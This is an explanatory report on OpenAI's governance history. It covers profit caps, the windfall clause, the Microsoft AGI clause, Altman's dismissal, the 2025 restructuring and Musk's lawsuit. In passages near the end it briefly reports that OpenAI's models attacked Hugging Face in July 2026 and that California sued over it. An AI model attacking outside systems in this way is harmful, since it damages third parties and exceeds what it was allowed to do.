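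OpenAI dropped its profit caps altogether in October 2025, when investors and the nonprofit received ordinary shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Altman testified that this happened only after OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about what the company needed to stay competitive.

### The windfall clause

A year after OpenAI introduced its cap, researchers at Oxford published a proposal that would apply to any AI company. A company would sign a binding contract, called a windfall clause, to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the full version of the proposal, received funding from several sources, including OpenAI.

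The payments would depend on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of the world's annual economic output. There would be four brackets, and as with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

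O'Keefe and colleagues expected world output to be $268 trillion in 2060. A company that earned $5 trillion in profit that year would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total would be $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. Apple earned about 0.06% of world output in 2018 and would have owed nothing. The researchers found no company that had ever reached 1%.

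At extreme levels of profit, OpenAI's cap was at first far more generous than the windfall clause. If OpenAI had paid out $5 trillion under its 2023 caps before any increase, more than $4.7 trillion would have gone to the nonprofit. But after 35 increases, the cap on Microsoft's $10 billion investment alone would have reached about $35 trillion if OpenAI had paid none of it. Even allowing for decades of inflation, that is probably more than the entire profit in the 2060 example. The growing cap would have failed in the scenario it was meant for, while the windfall clause keeps pace with the economy.

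A company might sign the clause because the expected cost is low when it signs. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, estimated that for a company with a 1% chance of windfall profits, the expected cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, not much more than the largest corporate donors gave each year. They argued that this also made the clause legal, since American courts judge a company's gifts by their expected cost at the time. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled companies racing to build AI and found that they would gain from joining in many scenarios, provided each believed the others would keep their word.

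Courts might not be able to make companies keep a promise to share windfall profits. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, argues that under English law a company would usually profit from breaking the contract just before a windfall. A judge might consider the coming profits too speculative to include in damages. The company could also sell its technology to a buyer who did not know about the promise, and a court would not undo the sale. The clause is cheap and legal to sign because a windfall is unlikely, but that would also make it hard to enforce. Promising shares would help, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to pay an uncertain sum.

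O'Keefe and colleagues had addressed some of these dangers. They proposed counting subsidiaries' profits, and argued that a company would be unwise to sell its technology for less than it was worth. They conceded that a company rich enough to owe the money would be among the most powerful organizations in the world and might find a loophole or bribe officials.

Others ask why a private contract should be used instead of taxes. An elected government can tax every company and decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes might be better overall, but pointed out that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could go to people in other countries. A national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, so on its own it would be a poor way to share AI's wealth with all of humanity.

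The forum writer Larks objected in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that a windfall clause could enrich the wrong people. Shareholders include pension funds and millions of small savers. In practice, a company's managers would choose who received the windfall. Chief executives would have more reason to race if they hoped to direct trillions of dollars to their favourite causes, or feared that a rival would do so. Larks suggested naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. The objection partly applies to OpenAI, since its profits above the cap would have gone to a nonprofit with Altman on its board.

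OpenAI had to compete for investors with companies that had no profit cap, and it gave up its own before the cap had produced anything for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that investors might prefer companies that hadn't signed a pledge to share windfall profits, and had suggested giving the public non-voting shares that ranked behind those of new investors.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

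OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained a separate promise about AGI. When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, which could sell products based on it but would have no rights to AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* points out that Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology as soon as OpenAI declared it had AGI.

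Altman relied on this arrangement when he told Congress in May 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". *Not for Private Gain* argues that this would have let the nonprofit offer cheap access to AGI or even hand control of it to a government. The arrangement went further than the profit cap because it covered power over the technology as well as the money.

The AGI clause depended on the Charter's definition of AGI, which is open to interpretation, and Microsoft stood to lose billions if the board read it loosely. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

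If that report is right, Microsoft could lose its rights only when OpenAI was able to pay its early investors in full. This condition protected Microsoft well, but it had little to do with what AI could do. A fairly ordinary product might have counted as AGI if it sold well enough, even though a system that outperformed humans at most work would not have counted if OpenAI had priced it cheaply.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the AGI clause in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, which the earlier clause had excluded. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its position as the only cloud company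 offering OpenAI's models to developers.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement. OpenAI (2026) said it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives that total as $38 billion. Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

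The public benefited somewhat because more companies can now offer OpenAI's models, but nobody announced a new way to reserve AGI for humanity's benefit. The original clause gave the nonprofit a say over AGI that no investor could share, and OpenAI traded it away while telling the public it expected to build AGI soon.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023, departures had reduced the nonprofit's board to six people. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora. The three outsiders needed one more vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

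On Friday, November 17, the board announced that it had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day.

Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Nadella testified in 2026 that he couldn't get a clear answer from the directors about their reasons. By Saturday he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team. On Monday he announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and he offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow. He told the court that he had feared a mass departure and didn't want recruiters to hire the staff away one by one.

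That same day, OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 signed, including Sutskever. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

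Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting seat, which it gave up in July 2024 after antitrust regulators began looking into it, according to a court order published by Law360.

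The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the report itself. WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the decision to dismiss him had not come from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board that month.

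### The two accounts under oath

In 2026 the former directors explained their decision in more detail at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described repeated crises and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She had joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it could do so only if managers kept the directors informed.

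Two of Altman's senior colleagues supported much of this. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and his habit of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and was sometimes deceptive.

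Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He admitted to telling the occasional lie but denied trying to deceive the board, and he blamed the conflict on misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He doubted that candour was the board's full reason for firing him, and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. He said he almost refused but returned because he thought the company and its mission were in danger.

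The board's stated reason was probably genuine. Four people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts under oath, and two of them were executives who had a lot to lose if OpenAI fell apart. Altman's best argument is that the board asked him back within a day. Directors who are sure that a chief executive can't be trusted don't usually do that, although they might if they suddenly feared that the company would collapse.

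It is harder to judge whether the dismissal served the mission. WilmerHale found no safety concerns behind it, but a board that supervises a possibly dangerous technology needs accurate information, so a lack of candour is itself a safety problem. Schizer made a similar argument when Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and wrongly told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

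### Legal control without staff or computers

The board's legal power worked as OpenAI had described it in 2019. Four directors removed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without a majority of shares behind them, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no vote. The directors reversed the decision themselves, without a court order, because they couldn't run the company without the people and computers it depended on.

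The staff were free to leave, and California law bars employers from stopping them joining a competitor. OpenAI had agreed to get its cloud computing from Microsoft. The investment deals also gave Microsoft "know-how" from OpenAI and a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Microsoft could therefore have hired the employees, given them computers and let them continue much of the same work.

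Microsoft's job offer made standing firm a poor way to protect the mission. Under the Charter, the directors could defend letting OpenAI fail if this kept a dangerous technology from being built carelessly. But Altman's team would have resumed the work inside Microsoft, an ordinary company with no profit cap or controlling charity. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors in deciding how best to serve the mission, Luciano-Adams reports. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more believable and gave Altman more leverage.

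OpenAI's staff used their leverage to overrule the board that was supposed to enforce the company's promise. They may have acted out of loyalty to Altman, to protect their shares, or because the directors had given them so little reason to agree. Google's staff had used the same kind of leverage against Project Maven in 2018 and won public limits on military AI.

The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. Nadella called their handling of the crisis "amateur city". If they had published examples from Sutskever's memo, or won over Microsoft and a few senior managers beforehand, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter. But consulting more people would have increased the risk that Altman would find out and rally the staff first.

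Microsoft also influenced the choice of the outgoing directors' successors. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had formally appointed the new one, which is true but does little to show who had the power to reject candidates. The old board had included specialists in AI policy and safety. Nadella said he had mostly proposed business leaders, because "I didn't think the challenge was safety".

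## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the OpenAI Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company, the power the board had used to dismiss Altman a year earlier. Legal scholars, charities and former employees objected, two attorneys general intervened, and OpenAI changed its plan. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and some authority over safety. But it gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps and received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the richest charity in the United States, though it has paid out less than 1% of its assets.

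### The plan to separate the charity from the company

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Not for Private Gain pointed out that this would have left the nonprofit with no more power over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI had also not committed to giving the new company the old mission.

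OpenAI said investors wanted a simpler capital structure, but according to press reports, some had made their funding conditional on removing the profit cap. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $40 billion, half of it conditional on the restructuring.

In its April 2025 letter to the attorneys general, Not for Private Gain argued that the plan was unlawful:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only a means to that end. Greg Brockman had once made the same point: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."
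2. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, the nonprofit's directors may do nothing that clearly threatens that purpose.
3. Control of a leading AI company is the best tool the nonprofit has, and no amount of money would do as much for its purpose.
4. Giving up control therefore threatens the purpose, whatever price the nonprofit gets.
5. It would also leave the attorneys general unable to hold the people in charge of OpenAI's technology to that purpose.

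The coalition also cited Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress against the plan. He had said that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission through nonprofit control, directors with a duty to the mission, a mostly independent board, capped profits and the nonprofit's authority over AGI. The coalition asked why safeguards he had called important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

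The argument depends mostly on the claim that control is worth more than money. Charities often sell valuable assets lawfully, and a nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars could pay for a great deal of safety research. But money alone would not let it stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model or decide who may use AGI.

OpenAI's best answer was that nonprofit control would achieve little if the company ran out of money, and that investors had turned the company down because of its structure. Later events weaken this as a reason for ending nonprofit control. OpenAI dropped the caps on investors' returns but kept the nonprofit in charge of appointing directors, and it still attracted investors at rising valuations. Investors were evidently willing to accept nonprofit control, even if they rejected the caps.

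### The reversal of May 2025

No court ruled on the coalition's argument, because OpenAI changed its plan first. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of OpenAI's intentions came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. The account is believable, even though the department has an interest in claiming credit. Either attorney general could have sued, and a long court case would have put half of SoftBank's money at risk. The coalition's letter probably helped by setting out a detailed legal case for suing only weeks before the reversal.

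After the reversal, OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps. The two states negotiated over the revised plan for the next five months. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first.

### What the agreement requires and who can enforce it

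Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Jennings secured very similar commitments before issuing a formal statement that she did not object. The table gives the main terms of the California memorandum.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | How someone could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and needs its written approval to change it | The nonprofit can refuse. The attorneys general can sue its directors if they approve a change that betrays the charitable purpose |
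| Power over directors | Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The nonprofit can use its special Class N shares. The attorneys general can challenge its directors if they misuse or neglect this power |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The rule is in the company's certificate, so the nonprofit could sue as a shareholder. Bonta could sue under the agreement |
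| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the nonprofit, can halt releases, and has a right of approval over the company's safety decisions | The nonprofit can enforce its contract with the company. Bonta receives a copy |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board | Anyone can check this, and Bonta could ask a court to order an appointment |
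| Independent directors | They form a majority of the company's board | Bonta could sue, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| Staff and technology | The company provides what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | If they disagree, the nonprofit's board has the last word |
| Notice | The nonprofit tells Bonta 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Bonta could ask a court to stop the change, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense |
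| Information | The company publishes a yearly report on its progress, and its managers meet Bonta's office every quarter | Bonta could sue. The public can read the reports but has no right to attend the meetings |

The agreement sets no fines, so if OpenAI broke it, a court would most likely order the company to do what it had promised. Only the attorney general and OpenAI can sue under it. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information. If OpenAI misled him, he could challenge the restructuring itself, though a court would be reluctant to undo it once millions of people had bought shares.

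The nonprofit controls the company only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the agreement leaves its board free to give them up. Nine of the 11 directors who would decide this also sit on the company's board. They would probably have to notify California Attorney General Rob Bonta first, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company, and he could argue that they were breaching their duty to the mission.

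Other shareholders can also remove a director if they have two-thirds of all votes, but they may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months without the nonprofit. If the nonprofit voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The required share falls as the nonprofit sells stock to pay for grants. With a 10% stake, the nonprofit could be outvoted by about 74% of the other shares. It would still choose the new director.

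### The first year of enforcement

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, gave the best evidence that part of the agreement works. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said the committee had formally asked for two delays to model releases and had caused others by requesting more information. He reported no pushback from the company.

Not for Private Gain gave OpenAI credit for this in its September 2026 review, but said the company may be in breach of three terms, which require it to put the mission first in safety decisions, give the nonprofit enough resources and have a mostly independent board. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that any staff help them oversee the company. The coalition also could not establish whether the committee knew of the warning signs before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face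 in July.

In mid-November Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over that attack, using state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses them of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta is seeking civil penalties, which the October agreement does not provide for.

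The suit also raises doubts about the agreement's information rights. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office timely information about its operations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, a year of regular meetings did not give the state the information it needed after the most serious incident so far. But Bonta showed that he was willing to take OpenAI to court, which makes any threat to use his other powers more credible.

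### What the public gave up and what it received

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit held a small capped stake and a right to every dollar above the investors' caps. It exchanged both for ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later.

Let V be the total that OpenAI eventually pays to all its owners, and C the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps. With the caps in place, the nonprofit gets nothing until V exceeds C, and then it gets V − C. As an ordinary shareholder with a share s, it gets sV, starting with the first dollar. The two arrangements are worth the same when V − C = sV, or

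V = C/(1 − s).

The nonprofit does better with shares than it would have with the caps if OpenAI pays out less than this amount, and worse if it pays out more.

The nonprofit's share in October 2025 was 26%, so s is 0.26. We set C at $250 billion, which is roughly the total that OpenAI's witness gave for the caps. The break-even point is then $250 billion/0.74, or about $338 billion. The table also includes a C of $1 trillion because the true figure may be much higher.

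| Total payout (V) | Nonprofit's part under caps of $250 billion | Under caps of $1 trillion | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | Nothing | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.351 trillion | $1.101 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

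The OpenAI Foundation's shares are better for the public than the former caps on investors' profits if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but worse if it becomes the most valuable company in history.

In the formula, V is the total that owners actually receive over the company's life. OpenAI's market value of about $500 billion in October 2025 is the wrong figure to use for V because it is an estimate that allows for risk and delay. Risk makes the old arrangement look better for the nonprofit. If OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing, the nonprofit could expect $375 billion on average with caps of $250 billion, compared with $130 billion from its shares.

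The model leaves out several things that favour the shares. C was not fixed, and ten of the planned 20% increases in Microsoft's largest cap would have raised C from $250 billion to about $562 billion and the break-even point to about $760 billion. The caps of later investors, which OpenAI has not disclosed, would push both figures up further. The nonprofit would also have been paid last, perhaps after decades, whereas it can sell shares and spend the money much sooner.

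OpenAI could correctly add that the total payout, V, depends on the structure, since a company that cannot attract investors will earn less. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion without caps, the nonprofit gets $260 billion. Under caps of $250 billion, it would have received at least that much from a total payout of $510 billion or more. In this case, dropping the caps would have had to nearly double the total payout for the nonprofit to gain.

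The warrant benefits the public, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. The nonprofit receives them if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year, which would make OpenAI worth roughly $5 trillion or more. At $5 trillion, the warrant would have to give the nonprofit another 69% of the company to match what it would get under caps of $250 billion, or another 54% to match caps of $1 trillion. No investor would have agreed to either. Not for Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed when it should be cautious.

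The nonprofit's percentage can also fall, as it does when OpenAI issues new shares and as it may if OpenAI gives the US government a stake. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the government 5%, without specifying where its own 5% would come from. Issuing new shares to the government would reduce the nonprofit's stake from 26% to 24.7%. If the 5% came entirely from the nonprofit's shares, the nonprofit would be left with 21%, and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

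The model also puts no price on the nonprofit's former authority over AGI, which it lost in the restructuring.

The nonprofit did better than it would have under OpenAI's first plan. In January 2025, press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the October valuation, those percentages would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion, but the nonprofit received a stake worth $130 billion. Opposition and negotiation probably account for much of the difference. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its leaders expect, though, the public very likely gave up more than it received when the new structure replaced the old one.

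### The richest charity in the country

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It has more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. But nearly all of its wealth is stock in OpenAI, which is unlisted, so the Foundation would lose most of its money if the company failed.

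Its spending has grown quickly from a very low level.

| Period or purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.6 million | Reported as grants |
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Reported as grants |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Awarded to more than 200 organizations |
| Year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | $1 billion approved by early December, several hundred million dollars paid out |
| Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged without a timetable; the 2026 money includes early instalments |

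The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from OpenAI's tax returns. The latest ones come from a Foundation spokesperson, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 in *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). The Foundation has approved as much as it promised for the year several months before the year ends, but it has paid out less than half a percent of its assets if "several hundred million" means less than $800 million.

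*Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. It therefore doesn't have to distribute about 5% of its assets a year, as private foundations generally do. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion a year.

The Foundation has good reasons to start spending slowly. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, its shares are hard to sell before a listing, and a charity that spends billions in a hurry will probably waste some of the money. But Not for Private Gain argues that the pace is odd for an organization whose leaders expect AGI so soon. Altman had recently said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system he would call AGI. On that timeline, the money would do the most good in the next few years.

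### What the Foundation pays for

In March 2026, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, set out plans for work in four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026).

The medical programme covers Alzheimer's disease, open health data and neglected diseases that kill or disable many people. Jacob Trefethen runs it. He previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. The resilience programme deals with dangers that AI creates or worsens, including engineered diseases, unsafe models and its effects on children. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs that programme.

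By autumn, the OpenAI Foundation's website listed three priority programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and helping charities and communities use AI. It no longer listed jobs separately, although the Foundation had joined RAISE US, a national nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, in June. The Foundation's September announcements included voice technology and forecasting for smallholder farmers, which are closer to the idea of sharing AI with all of humanity than most of what it had funded before.

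OpenAI's community grants grew out of advice from a commission on philanthropy that it convened in April 2025. The commission, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, urged OpenAI to give the nonprofit far more resources and to consult communities widely about AI's effects on them, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then set up the People-First AI Fund, which awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), for work such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans. Another $9.5 million followed in June 2026, and the Foundation planned to give $50 million more by the end of the year.

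Not for Private Gain accepts that these worthwhile causes fit the mission, but objects to who pays for some of them. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have supported RAISE US with company money, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If the company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation saved OpenAI's shareholders money without adding anything for workers.

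The coalition's larger worry is that the Foundation treats grantmaking as its whole job. Taylor testified in Musk's case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe all its duties. But the Foundation had hired people to make grants and apparently nobody to help supervise the company. It also had not filled its top job by September.

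### The critics' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, is very probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the advocacy group Economic Security California. The *Report Card* describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, and the Economic Security Project announced that EyesOnOpenAI had sent Bonta a letter during Musk's lawsuit urging him to revisit the agreement.

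The critics concluded that on nonprofit control, OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" but "not the intent". They complained that the Foundation waited until September to appoint Paul Christiano, its second director who does not sit on the company's board, and suspected that the appointment was a publicity move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing supports their suspicion, but the appointment still matters because Christiano has no duty to the company's shareholders. He and Kolter can ask questions and object on the record, though the other nine directors can outvote them.

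The critics' most serious charge concerns the financial interests of OpenAI's leaders. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. OpenAI has also been in talks to buy electricity from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion. Altman's holdings in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

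The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The directors' financial stakes alone don't prove that, because a conflict of interest is harmful only if it affects a decision. OpenAI may have needed Cerebras's chips and paid a fair price, and directors can recuse themselves from votes on companies they partly own, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. The agreement requires the company to have conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors. Not for Private Gain found no public details of the policies and no confirmation that the committees exist. The company's board also judges its own members' independence, so a director with a stake in a supplier can count as independent if colleagues agree.

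The House Oversight Committee also opened an investigation into the issue, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

OpenAI's public replies to its critics have mostly been general. When a group of state attorneys general began a wider investigation in June 2026, a spokesperson said the company was cooperating and took their concerns "seriously", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A spokesperson also said the Foundation's shares would support the mission, and OpenAI has described the Foundation as the likely "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. OpenAI could fairly answer criticism of the overlap between the boards by saying that the states asked for one more separate director and got one. Bonta and Jennings also accepted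 the overlap when they signed.

The company could answer many of these questions in the annual public report that the agreement requires. It had not published the first one when Not for Private Gain completed its September review, about a month before the agreement's anniversary. The coalition had asked that the report explain what counts as a safety decision, what the safety committee has done, and which directors are independent.

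### Where the stock market listing stands

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Three months later, Sam Altman ruled out going public that year, saying that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments and the rest of the industry (Ma, 2026).

By December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Safety may well have been a real reason for the delay, but weak demand would also be a good commercial reason to wait.

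The private sale would hardly affect the Foundation's percentage stake, since $20 billion is less than 2% of the target valuation. If the Foundation still owned 26%, its shares would be worth about $325 billion at that valuation. A listing would let it sell them more easily and give away much more each year. It could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors, as long as it kept the Class N shares.

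New investors may not like buying into a company whose directors they cannot choose and whose safety committee can halt its products. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both powers will remain after the listing. The company cannot remove the Class N rights without the Foundation's written approval and three weeks' notice to Bonta, so he would have a chance to go to court if it tried to weaken them before the sale.

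## Musk v. Altman: the attempt to enforce the founding promise in court

While California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, Elon Musk was suing to enforce its founding promise. He had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning the charity he had helped fund into a business that made other people rich. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

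### Gifts for a stated purpose

Donors usually lose control of their money once they give it to a charity. But a donor who gives for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust, which obliges the charity to use the money for that purpose. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial and explained that a charitable trust requires a donor who intends to create one, some property and a charitable purpose (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes doesn't.

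Musk said he had given money for AI that would benefit the public, on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. He claimed that OpenAI breached this trust by moving its staff and technology into a company that could pay investors. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit gained at his expense. He had started with 26 claims, including fraud, but only these two remained against OpenAI when the jury deliberated. In a third claim, he accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach.

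Musk's lawyer Steven Molo repeatedly told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). But a museum may lawfully own a shop, so OpenAI did not necessarily breach a trust by creating a for-profit company in 2019. Musk had to show that the company later took over the nonprofit, and that he sued soon enough afterwards.

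### What Musk had to prove

To win on the charitable trust, Musk needed to succeed on five points.

| Musk had to show that | His case | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| He had the right to sue | A donor can enforce the terms of his own gift | A donor has no such right, and Musk had given through intermediaries |
| His gifts had specific terms | He gave to a nonprofit that would open-source its work | The money came with no strings attached |
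| The terms ruled out a for-profit turn | The other founders assured him in 2017 that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit | Nobody promised that it would stay one forever, and Musk had supported a for-profit himself |
| OpenAI broke the terms | It left the nonprofit as a "shell" and enriched investors and insiders | It is still driven by its mission and needed investors to compete with Google |
| He sued in time | He learned the full extent of the change only in 2022 or 2023 | He knew about the for-profit company by 2019 |

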